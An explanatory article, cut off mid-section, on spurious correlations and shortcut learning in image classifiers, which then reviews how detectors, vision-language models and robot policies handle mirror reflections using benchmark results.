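# Spurious correlations and shortcut learning in computer vision, with mirror reflections as a test case

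## How an image classifier learns from labelled examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories, or classes. The list might be cow and camel, healthy lung and pneumonia, or a thousand everyday objects. The program learns from examples instead of following rules written by hand. Engineers collect photographs, attach the correct class (the label) to each, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels.

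This works very well, but it has a known weakness. Photographs of one kind of thing often share other properties, such as a background or a type of camera, and a classifier can use those to reach the right answers. Researchers call the association between such a property and the label a spurious correlation, and a decision rule that relies on it a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many of the known cases, including networks that recognise cows on grassland but not elsewhere, and a pneumonia detector that had mostly learned to tell one hospital's X-rays from another's.

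Mirrors are a less settled case because a model that misinterprets a reflection may have relied on a spurious cue, or it may lack an ability the task requires. A reflection shows a real object where the object is not, often with left and right reversed. Telling the two causes of error apart first requires knowing what training determines about a classifier's behaviour and what it leaves open.

### From pixels to a label

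A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. An image of 800 by 600 pixels, the example used in a University of Washington lecture (Krishna, 2026), contains 1.44 million numbers. A classifier has to use these numbers to assign a label, such as "cow" for a photograph of a cow in a field. If a cloud passes over the field, nearly all the numbers change, but the correct label stays the same.

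MIT's *Introduction to Learning*, a chapter of a computer vision textbook, uses a photograph of a guitarfish, a kind of ray. Suppose that photograph goes into ViT-Base, a model that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes. Software first shrinks the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers in all. The vision encoder, which makes up nearly all of the model, turns these into a list of 768 numbers called the representation. Nobody decides beforehand what each number should stand for. One might track fins and another blue water, but most will track nothing that has a name.

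A last layer then gives every class a score. For "guitarfish" it multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight belonging to that class and adds up the results, and it does the same with other weights for every other class. The scores $z_k$ can be any size, so a function known as softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$\hat{y}_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If one class scores one point higher than another, the model gives it about 2.7 times the probability. The model predicts the class with the highest probability. In the textbook's example, it gives the correct class, "guitarfish", a probability of about 40 per cent.

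### Training as lowering an average

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and ViT-Base has 86 million of them. Before training, their values are more or less arbitrary, and so are the model's answers. Training needs a measure of how bad an answer is, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, which for a single photograph is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. It is used instead of a count of mistakes because, as the MIT chapter explains, minimising that count directly is computationally intractable.

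For the guitarfish, the loss is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. If the model had assigned 90 per cent to the correct label, the loss would have been 0.11; at 1 per cent, it would have been 4.6. Cross-entropy falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct label, and it is highest when the model is confidently wrong. It does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes.

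Ordinary training searches for the model with the lowest average loss over all the training examples. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), "risk" being the expected loss and "empirical" meaning that one estimates it from the examples at hand:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \dots + \ell(f(x_N), y_N)}{N}$$

Here $f$ is a model, $x_1$ the first photograph and $y_1$ its label, $N$ the number of examples, and $\ell$ the loss on a single example. ERM picks the model with the smallest $\hat{R}(f)$ from all those the chosen design can produce. In practice, the search goes in small steps. The training program runs a batch of photographs through the model (4,096 at a time for Dosovitskiy and colleagues), works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it,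 and takes the next batch. ImageNet, the dataset behind much of this research, has about 1.3 million labelled photographs in a thousand classes.

The formula contains photographs, labels and the model's outputs, but no term for the reason behind an output. A model that assigns 99 per cent to "guitarfish" because of the fish's outline gets the same loss as one that does so because of the hands holding the fish. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) add a third item to each image and label, the spurious attribute (the background, say), and point out that the optimisation takes no account of it. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) write that minimising training error leads machines into "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data".

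In a 2024 MIT lecture, the computer scientist Sara Beery showed an extreme case in which every handwritten 4 has one white pixel in the top left corner and every handwritten 9 has it one place further along. A classifier trained on these images can separate the two digits perfectly from that pixel alone, which counts as success under the formula. Its output then no longer depends on the handwriting, and moving the pixel flips the answer.

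### Kinds of encoder

The same training method can be used for encoders with quite different designs. A convolutional network passes small filters over the image, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge or a patch of fur. It stacks many layers of these filters, so that later layers respond to larger and more complex patterns. Its design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern is the same wherever it appears in the image. ResNet-50, which appears often in this literature, is a convolutional network.

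A vision transformer divides an image into square patches, such as 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels for a 224 × 224 image, and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer. Little else about the layout of images is built in, so the model must learn from data which patches are adjacent. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that it performed somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet, but better when trained on much larger datasets.

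CLIP uses existing network designs but replaces class labels with captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million web images and their accompanying text. Training brings the numbers that encode each image close to those of its own caption and moves them away from those of the other captions in the batch. To classify a photograph, CLIP encodes the class names as text and picks the one whose numbers are closest to the photograph's. It matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images.

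A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Usually, a vision encoder, often one trained like CLIP, feeds its output into a large language model, which generates the answer. A VLM has no fixed list of classes because the user sets the task by asking a question.

Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what an encoder's output contains. They freeze the encoder, train a single linear layer to predict some property from its output, and use that layer's accuracy to measure how directly the output encodes the property.

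### The held-out test set and distribution shift

A low training loss does not show that a model will classify new photographs well, because a large model can fit the peculiarities of the photographs it was trained on. The standard remedy, as Gardos (2026) explains in *Generalization*, is to keep some data out of training and measure the model's error on it. Test accuracy is the share of these held-out photographs that the model classifies correctly, and a reported accuracy of 90 per cent normally refers to this figure.

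Researchers commonly gather one collection of photographs and split it at random into training and test sets, as Geirhos and colleagues describe. The images in both sets are then drawn from the same source, which statisticians call independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This makes the test score a fair estimate of how the classifier will do on similar photographs, but it also means that both sets share any patterns particular to the collection. If nine in ten cows in the collection stand on grass, about nine in ten cows in the test set do too, and a classifier that relies on grass will label those cows correctly.

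Researchers sometimes deliberately make the training and test sets similar. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the best-known set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers working under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST carefully shuffled them so that both sets would have a similar mix of writers. This made comparisons between models cleaner, but it also discarded the information about what changes from one writer to the next, which one would want for telling a stable property from an accidental one.

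Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. Lecture notes on *distribution shift* from the University of Pennsylvania list several forms. In one, covariate shift, the kinds of images change but the right label for any given image does not. The notes give the example of a cats-and-dogs classifier used in a place where people photograph dogs mostly outdoors. A cow on a beach is another example. In other forms, the mix of classes changes, so that a rare animal becomes common.

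Beery says that the training and test distributions are never equal in the real world. Conditions change when snow falls, a manufacturer updates the camera, or a wildlife project moves to a new valley. In her own field, identifying animals in pictures from fixed cameras, she reports a drop of about 16 per cent (on a score that counts every species equally) between cameras the model had seen in training and cameras it had not. She also warns that off-the-shelf tools split data at random by default, which often leads people to greatly overestimate how well their model works.

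*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) states that the ERM formula, by definition, measures error only on data from the training distribution, so it does not determine performance on any other distribution. Models with equal test scores may therefore perform differently under a distribution shift.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, identical except for the random seed, the number that sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. On the ordinary test set, drawn from the same distribution as the training images, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same test images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose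 to 2.4 points. The small differences on the ordinary test did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the altered images.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The standard example in this field, which Arjovsky and colleagues use, is an imagined collection of images in which most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns it into a small artificial dataset in which the background signal is a hundred times as large as the animal's. This section uses a version with invented round numbers.

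Suppose the test set has 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. Nine in ten cows stand on grass, and nine in ten camels stand on sand. One rule classifies each animal by its shape. It gets one photograph in ten wrong on both grass and sand, because some animals are far away or half hidden. Another rule uses only the ground, labelling any animal on grass a cow and any animal on sand a camel.

| Test photographs | Number | Right by the animal rule | Right by the ground rule |
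|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 450 | 405 | 450 |
| Cows on sand | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Camels on sand | 450 | 405 | 450 |
| Camels on grass | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Both rules score 90 per cent. If each assigns 90 per cent probability to the class it picks, they also have the same average cross-entropy, about 0.33. A random split gives the training set the same proportions, so ERM does not favour either rule. In a new collection where half the cows and half the camels stand on sand, the animal rule still scores 90 per cent, but the ground rule scores 50, no better than chance. On a farm by the sea where all the cows are on sand, the ground rule misclassifies every cow.

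A model can also learn to combine the two rules, assigning about 99 per cent probability to the answer when animal and ground agree and splitting the probability evenly when they conflict. Its test accuracy is again 90 per cent if it chooses at random when the probabilities are equal, but its average loss is only about 0.18, so ERM favours it over the rule that uses the animal alone. Its accuracy on the new collection is 70 per cent.

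## What makes a correlation spurious and a feature a shortcut

On an ordinary test set, the ground rule and the animal rule both classify 90 per cent of the cows and camels correctly, yet most people would call only the ground rule a shortcut. They must therefore be using a criterion other than the test score. Researchers have proposed several, which give the same result for cows on grass but different results for harder cases.

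### Coincidence, common cause and causation

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other. It arises either by chance or because a third thing causes both. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate both possibilities with the moon. Air quality varies with the moon's phase in one sample of data, but the pattern disappears in a new sample. The correlation between the tides and the brightness of the night is more durable, because the moon's phase affects both. It is still spurious, since changing the tide would not brighten the night, but it is useful because a model that predicted tides from night-time light might do fairly well.

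In bird photos, the habitat in the background is correlated with whether the bird is labelled a waterbird, but neither causes the other. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that a bird's build and abilities influence both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Some machine-learning papers use that word for the misleading background itself, which Steinmann and colleagues advise against.

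Under a causal criterion, a correlation between a feature and a label is spurious if intervening to change the feature would not change the label. A cow moved from a field to a beach is still a cow, so the correlation between grass and cows is spurious. This criterion is hard to apply to a collection of photographs, which contains no such interventions and shows animals only where photographers found them.

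The direction of causation also matters. Arjovsky and colleagues construct a small numerical example in which a variable $X_1$, with variance $\sigma^2$, influences the target $Y$, and $Y$ in turn influences $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1$$

The task is to predict $Y$. Its link with $X_2$ is causal and involves neither coincidence nor a common cause. The best linear prediction from both variables is

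$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2$$

The weight on $X_2$ is about 0.91 when $\sigma^2$ is 10 and about 0.95 when $\sigma^2$ is 20. The best weight for a predictor that uses only $X_1$ is exactly 1 in both cases. If something fixes $X_2$ at a million, the predictor that uses both variables is off by roughly 900,000, while the one that uses only $X_1$ is unaffected. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore call the correlation with $X_2$ spurious, although it is not spurious under the statistical definition.

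Discarding every effect of the label would not work either. A cow has its outline because it is a cow, and a classifier should use that outline. In any case, few researchers use a causal definition. Bell and Wang found one in only 12 of 287 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts.

### Instability across environments

Arjovsky and colleagues define a correlation as spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. They use the word "environment" for the conditions under which a batch of data was collected, such as a particular country, hospital or year. If 80 per cent of the cows in one country's photographs stand in green pasture and 90 per cent do in another's, the association between cows and pasture is strong in both countries but differs in strength. The features that make a cow recognisable should be present in both.

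Researchers can check this criterion with data from several sources. It also fits the example with $X_2$, whose weight changes from one environment to the next. However, the check can only find instability that appears in the collected environments. If 90 per cent of cows stood on grass in both countries, grass would look stable, but the classifier could still misclassify a cow on a beach.

The criterion also depends on which future environments count. Bell and Wang argue that no rule can work on every conceivable collection of images, so requiring complete generality would make every correlation spurious. Even a cow's shape doesn't help identify it in thick fog. Arjovsky and colleagues require a correlation to hold only across changes that don't affect how the label comes about. Bell and Wang reply that the underlying causes are almost never known, so it is hard to tell which changes qualify.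 In practice, researchers pick a new test set, and a cue that still works in another city may fail on another continent.

### Groups and the Waterbirds dataset

The most widely used formal approach avoids causes and futures altogether and divides the data into groups. Ye and colleagues define a spurious correlation as an association between an image's label $y$ and its spurious attribute $a$ in which the same value of $a$ occurs with more than one class in the training data. Each pair $g = (y, a)$ is a group. A model's worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on whichever group it handles worst:

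$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \text{accuracy on group } g$$

The standard test bed for this approach is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built from two existing collections for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut each bird out of its photograph along its outline and pasted it onto a new background. One class contains seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, and the other contains all remaining birds. The water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95 per cent of the seabirds and waterfowl appear on water backgrounds, and 95 per cent of the other birds appear on land backgrounds.

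The table gives the number of training images in each group and how many of them two crude rules would classify correctly. One rule uses only the background, and the other labels every bird a landbird.

| Group | Training images | Right by the background rule | Right by always answering "landbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 3,498 | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0 | 184 |
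| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 0 |
| All | 4,795 | 4,555 | 3,682 |

The background rule gets 95.0 per cent of the training images right without using any pixels of the bird. Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each class in the test set on land and half on water, so the rule scores 50 per cent there. Its worst-group accuracy is 0, since it misclassifies every landbird on water and every waterbird on land.

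Real classifiers do better than this. A ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained by ERM reached an average test accuracy of 97.3 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0 per cent, so it must have used the birds to some extent. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8 per cent, but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7 per cent.

Sagawa and colleagues calculate these averages by weighting each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 per cent of that set, so an error rate of 40 per cent in that group lowers the average accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The weighted average estimates accuracy on a test set with the same mix of groups as the training set. A plain average over the balanced test set would give rare combinations far more influence.

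The same pattern appears in real photographs. Sagawa and colleagues trained a classifier on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The classifier's average accuracy was 94.8 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy was 41.1 per cent.

Groups make the problem measurable, but a definition based on them excludes the most extreme cases. Steinmann and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every waterbird photograph carries a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph does. Each value of the attribute occurs with only one class, so the definition of Ye and colleagues does not apply, even though the signature has nothing to do with birds. The handwritten digits with a white pixel in the corner are another example. Such datasets also contain no conflict examples, so nobody can measure accuracy on those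 groups. Steinmann and colleagues rightly conclude that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version of the survey, gives a reason that does not depend on groups. It describes the features as non-essential and explains that they tend to change when real-world data shift.

### Relevance, and who decides it

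Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation between an image feature and the label spurious when the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Under these definitions, a dataset may contain many spurious correlations that a particular model never uses as shortcuts.

Correlations also differ in origin. Waterbirds really do spend more time on water, so even a perfect sample of the world's birds would contain that association. The photographer's signature gets into the data only because of how someone gathered the pictures, and more careful collection can remove it.

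The literature has many names for shortcut learning and related problems. "Clever Hans" behaviour, for example, means relying on a shortcut. The term comes from a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's involuntary body language. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods that researchers developed under these separate names.

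A feature can be relevant for one task and spurious for another, even when the photographs and their statistics are the same. Steinmann and colleagues note that if the aim were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance would be spurious.

Bell and Wang go further and argue that spuriousness is usually not a property of the data. They recorded why each of the 287 papers they reviewed called a correlation bad, allowing more than one reason per paper. In 44 per cent of the papers, the reason was that the correlation fails to generalise, in 36 per cent that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28 per cent that it is harmful, and in 18 per cent that a human would not use it. These reasons can conflict. Gender predicts blond hair in CelebA, and researchers object to a model that uses it largely because gender is a sensitive attribute. But a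 system meant to outperform doctors might need to use cues that no doctor would.

One of their examples is an ImageNet photograph of a person posing with a catch, labelled "tench", a freshwater fish. The person counts as irrelevant because ImageNet has a class for tench but none for anglers. If it had a class for anglers, the person in the same photograph would count as relevant.

I find the argument persuasive

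 as far as it goes, but it does not make the matter arbitrary. Once someone has stated the task and the conditions of use, whether a given rule works under those conditions is a question of fact, and a test can answer it.

### Rules that fit, rules that pass, and the intended rule

Geirhos and colleagues focus on the model, sorting its possible decision rules into nested sets. They use pictures of stars and moons as an example. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right.

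The outermost set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the image has a white pixel. A smaller set within it contains the rules that give the right answers on the training images. Some of these rules fail the ordinary test, which uses new images from the same source, and those that pass form a still smaller set. For stars and moons, this set contains at least three rules: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Only the intended rule, shape, still works when the objects move or change size, so the other two are shortcuts.

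Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network with three fully connected layers on these images. It did very well on the ordinary test, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer correlated with category, so it had learned the location rule. They add that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

All three rules pass the ordinary test, however many images it contains. Only a test designed to break one of the associations can distinguish them, and someone has to think of that test. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder" and that nobody can write it down for complex problems.

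Trained models also don't fit neatly into the sets, because a model can rely on a shortcut only partly. The ResNet-50 with 60 per cent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds followed neither the pure background rule nor the intended one.

### Neighbouring problems

An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails on held-out images from the same source, so an ordinary test exposes it, whereas a shortcut passes that test. A model can both overfit and use a shortcut. The ResNet-50 classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly, but did much worse on its weakest group at test time. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains that a large model can produce this kind of result by using the background for most images and memorising the few for which the background is misleading.

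An adversarial example is an image altered, often invisibly, to make a model get it wrong. The attacker searches for a change that works on the model and does not need to know of any association in the training data. The boundary between adversarial examples and shortcuts is not sharp, though. Geirhos and colleagues count some fine patterns that people can barely see as shortcut features. An attacker can also plant a spurious correlation during training. In the backdoor attacks that Steinmann and colleagues describe, the attacker adds a few training images that carry a small coloured patch and a chosen label. The trained model then assigns that label to any image with the patch.

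Class imbalance means that some classes have many more examples than others. Waterbirds has this problem too, with 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds. Always answering "landbird" gets 77 per cent of the training images right but has a worst-group accuracy of 0, the same as the background rule, so distinguishing them requires looking at the accuracy on all four groups. Balancing the classes would not remove the shortcut. Discarding landbirds at random until 1,113 remained would still leave about 95 per cent of them on land, and the background rule would still score about 95 per cent.

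Labelling errors can make the background more predictive of the label if they depend on the background, but not if they are random. If annotators tend to call a gull in a forest a landbird, for example, the background helps determine the label. If the same people labelled the test set, a model that makes the same mistake by relying on the background will be scored as correct.

A model may also fail because an image is unlike anything it was trained on. The fifty ResNet-50 copies did badly on the heavily pixelated ImageNet photographs, which contained no familiar cue that pointed to a wrong class. When a model relies on a shortcut, its errors depend on the cue. For example, it labels cows on sand as camels but classifies them correctly when the usual background is restored. Reflections are hard to classify partly because an object in a mirror can be both unfamiliar and misleading.

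### A keyboard beside a mouse

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a photograph shows a computer mouse, and a keyboard is visible. People put both on a desk because they have a computer, and the keyboard does not cause the mouse to be there, so the correlation is spurious by both the statistical and the causal definition. It is also unstable, since shops photograph mice on their own. Bell and Wang discuss the nearest published case, in which researchers called flowers spurious for ImageNet's insect classes because a flower is not part of an insect.

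Yet ignoring the keyboard would sometimes be a mistake. Suppose 90 per cent of photographs with a mouse include a keyboard, compared with 10 per cent of photographs without a mouse. If the keyboard is otherwise independent of what the mouse looks like, seeing it multiplies the odds of a mouse by nine. If a blurred grey lump is equally likely to be a mouse or a stone, seeing the keyboard raises the probability that it is a mouse from 50 to 90 per cent, which is a sensible conclusion in an office.

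In a shop's catalogue, the missing keyboard divides the odds of a mouse by nine. The classifier's probability for a clearly visible mouse falls from 99 per cent to about 92, and for the blurred one it falls to 10 per cent. A classifier that combines the keyboard cue with the mouse's appearance makes some extra mistakes in the catalogue, but only where the mouse is hard to see. A classifier that bases its answer only on whether it detects a keyboard will miss every mouse in the catalogue. The keyboard is a spurious cue for both classifiers, but only the second detects keyboards instead of mice.

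People use context as well. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that humans recognise objects faster in expected surroundings, but that missing context reduces human accuracy much less than a network's.

### A background that never fails

The opposite case is a background that stays reliable wherever the model is used. For example, a classifier might only ever process pictures from two fixed cameras, one over open sea and one in a forest. If seabirds never enter the forest and landbirds never cross the water, the background always indicates which kind of bird is in the picture.

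This correlation is still spurious under the statistical and causal definitions, as is the one between tides and moonlight. It is not spurious under the instability criterion, because it holds in every environment that matters. The group definition does not apply, since each background occurs with only one class. For Steinmann and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the user wants to know what the bird looks like or only which label is correct.

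A user who only needs correct labels at those two sites has little reason to object to the background rule, which is easy to compute and works. But past accuracy cannot establish that the condition will continue to hold. If no conflict examples have appeared, the rule's record is the same whether they are impossible or merely rare. If the survey is also meant to detect seabirds that turn up inland, the rule is useless for that from the start, since it will label every such bird a landbird.

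## Objects seen in mirrors and windows

*Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (Nautilus, 2015) opens with the journalist David Berreby visiting Manuela Veloso, a professor of computer science and robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, nineteen floors up in a Brooklyn office tower. They could see chairs, desks, lamps and papers in the windows of the tower across the street, but these were reflections of offices lit by the afternoon sun on their own side of the street, probably in their own building. Veloso asked, "How would a robot figure that out?"

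The July 2015 article does not describe any robot that actually mistook those desks for real ones. Researchers have since tested detectors, vision-language models and robots on similar scenes, and most of these systems did badly.

### Three different errors

A robot looking at those windows could make three kinds of error. It might misclassify a reflected desk as a bed. It might recognise the desk but place it in the building opposite, where there is no such desk. Or it might get the position of a real desk wrong, for example by reaching for a point between the desk and its reflection.

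An image classifier can make only the category error, because it outputs a label without a location. If it labels a photograph of those windows "desk", it is arguably right. Phantoms and position errors become possible when a system has to state where objects are or act on their locations.

The geometry of a flat mirror explains why phantoms are hard to spot. Light from a point $p$ reaches the camera as if it came from a point $p'$ equally far behind the glass:

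$$p' = p - 2\,[(p - m)\cdot n]\,n$$

Here $m$ is any point on the mirror, and $n$ is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to its surface. The bracket gives the distance from the object to the mirror's plane, so the formula moves the point back by twice that distance. Suppose a camera is 2 metres in front of a mirror and a chair is 1 metre in front of the mirror. The chair's image lies 1 metre behind the glass, so the image is 3 metres from the camera if it is straight ahead.

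The camera receives nearly the same light from the chair's reflection as it would from a reversed copy of the chair 3 metres away behind an open doorway. Most of the clues that this is a reflection lie outside the chair, such as a frame, a smudge on the glass, or a second view of the same chair. The formula also gives the real chair's position from that of its image, but only if the viewer knows where the mirror's plane is.

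### Finding mirrors and labelling reflections

Early work concentrated on finding the mirror. *Where Is My Mirror?* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2019) showed that Mask R-CNN, a program that outlines each object it recognises, also outlined reflected objects as if they were real. Depth data in NYU-v2, a dataset of indoor scenes, had a similar fault, because a Kinect sensor had recorded distances to the reflected scene instead of the distance to the mirror.

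Yang and colleagues took 4,018 photographs of mirrors with smartphones, outlined the mirrors by hand and trained a network called MirrorNet to find them. MirrorNet compares each part of an image with its surroundings to detect abrupt changes in colour, texture and content, which is roughly how people notice the edge of a mirror. The researchers left out photographs in which a mirror filled more than 95 per cent of the frame, because even a person might not recognise the mirror.

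Because a mirror's outline does not show which objects are real, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) labelled the objects themselves in *Towards Reflected Object Detection*. Their 21,059 images show ten kinds of everyday object, including chairs, cups and carrots. Each object is labelled with a box, a category and a "real" or "reflected" tag. The team added an output for the tag to five existing detectors and trained them on 70 per cent of the images.

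The detectors' scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds the objects, places the boxes accurately and raises few false alarms. The best of the five scored about 0.70 for the category, 0.72 for the tag and 0.54 when both had to be right. Mistakes typically involved dim backgrounds or reflected backgrounds that resembled the real ones. Detectors can evidently learn a good deal about the difference between real and reflected objects if the training labels record it. But the test images came from the same collection, so the scores do not show whether this knowledge would carry over to other mirrors and rooms.

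### Questions about reflections

Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Depth Lies*, tested vision-language models on a wider range of problems. Their benchmark, MIRA-Bench, appeared in October 2026 and contains 1,011 photographs of 525 scenes, with 14,140 questions. The reflecting surfaces include flat and convex mirrors, window glass, car side mirrors, water and screens. Each photograph comes with a depth map, a second image in which every pixel records a distance.

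Some questions are about what is visible where, such as which real object a reflection belongs to. Others are about the layout of the real scene, such as whether a reflected chair is really to the left of a table. The rest are about action, such as whether the camera could reach an object or whether moving forward would risk a collision.

For each object, the model answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the object is visible only in a reflection, only directly, or both ways. It gets credit only if all three answers are right, so guessing succeeds about one time in eight. For a question about real position, it must choose correctly among three options on each of three axes (left to right, up and down, front to back), so guessing succeeds one time in 27.

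The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For people, each range runs from their score with photographs alone to their score with both photographs and depth maps.

| | All questions | Real, reflected or both | Real position from a reflection | Collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.0–90.7 | 85.1–92.3 | 79.3–85.0 | 90.2–91.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.1 | 37.4 | 16.8 | 60.0 |
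| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.7 | 31.7 | 22.3 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3 | 30.5 | 17.7 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.4 | 32.5 | 2.9 | 38.3 |
| Guessing | 14.1 | 12.3 | 3.7 | 33.3 |

Yin and colleagues tested ten models: those in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five open models (Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, InternVL3-8B and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny). The strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, were not tested, so the 40.1 per cent figure is weak evidence of what the best AI can do now. There are signs of progress even among these ten. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right next camera movement 39.6 per cent of the time, whereas none of the other nine got above 15.0 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

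The researchers drew the outlines of the reflecting surfaces onto the images, so failure to find the mirror does not explain the scores. To check how much the outlines helped, they also ran Qwen3.5-9B without them, and its overall accuracy fell from 31.3 to 30.3 per cent.

Adding depth maps to the plain photographs left the same model's overall score almost unchanged at 29.6 per cent, but cut its accuracy on collision questions from 52.6 to 36.0 per cent. The chair example suggests why. A depth sensor facing the mirror may record 3 metres, although a robot moving forward would hit the glass after 2. A model that relies on the depth map will answer that the way is clear.

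This result should be treated with some caution because the percentages are consistent with a set of only 175 collision questions, with 92 right answers before and 63 after, and Yin and colleagues give no error bars. In their control with 10,000 questions about scenes without reflections, depth maps changed the accuracy of four models by less than one percentage point. But those questions concerned spatial relations, and Qwen3.5-9B's average over all of MIRA-Bench also barely changed, so the control does not show how depth maps affect collision judgements in a room without mirrors.

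### Robot arms

A robot's movements can reveal more about its error than a wrong answer does, because its arm has to move to a particular place. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (November 2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues introduced RoboDojo-Mirror, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as stacking blocks, folding clothes and inserting tubes. They tested five robot policies, which are programs that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Each policy attempted eight tasks under four conditions: no mirror, one upright mirror at the edge of the table, two upright mirrors, and a mirrored tabletop.

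The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column is the drop in percentage points, averaged over the three mirror conditions.

| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 10.8 |
| VPP2 | 72.5 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 27.5 | 40.6 |
| WALL-OSS | 67.5 | 21.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 46.9 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
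| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 56.7 |

Unlike the other four models, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, looks at the camera images, calls a tool that moves the arm, and looks again, up to 100 times per run. Its success rate fell the least, but Liu and colleagues ran it only 40 times per condition, against 120 for each of the others. It succeeded in 26 runs with no mirror, 25 with one mirror, and 21 and 19 in the other two conditions. The 95 per cent interval for its average drop is 1.7 to 20.0 percentage points.

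Astra's better results may come partly from its ability to recover from mistakes, and do not necessarily mean that it interpreted the reflections correctly. It touched the mirrors in 55 per cent of runs with one mirror and 85 per cent with two, more often than any other policy. In a separate test, a T-shaped block was touching a mirror and the robot had to push it away. Astra often changed course after hitting the glass, and it succeeded in all 15 runs.

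#### How much of the drop comes from the reflection?

An upright mirror is also an obstacle, and the policies may never have seen a large board at the edge of the table. Liu and colleagues therefore tested two of the policies with matte panels of the same size and position in place of the mirrors. The success rates with panels can be calculated from the number of matched runs that failed only with the mirror and the number that failed only with the panel. WALL-OSS, for example, succeeded in 26 of 120 runs with one mirror. Nine runs failed only with the mirror and four only with the panel, so it succeeded in 31 of 120 runs with the panel, or 25.8 per cent.

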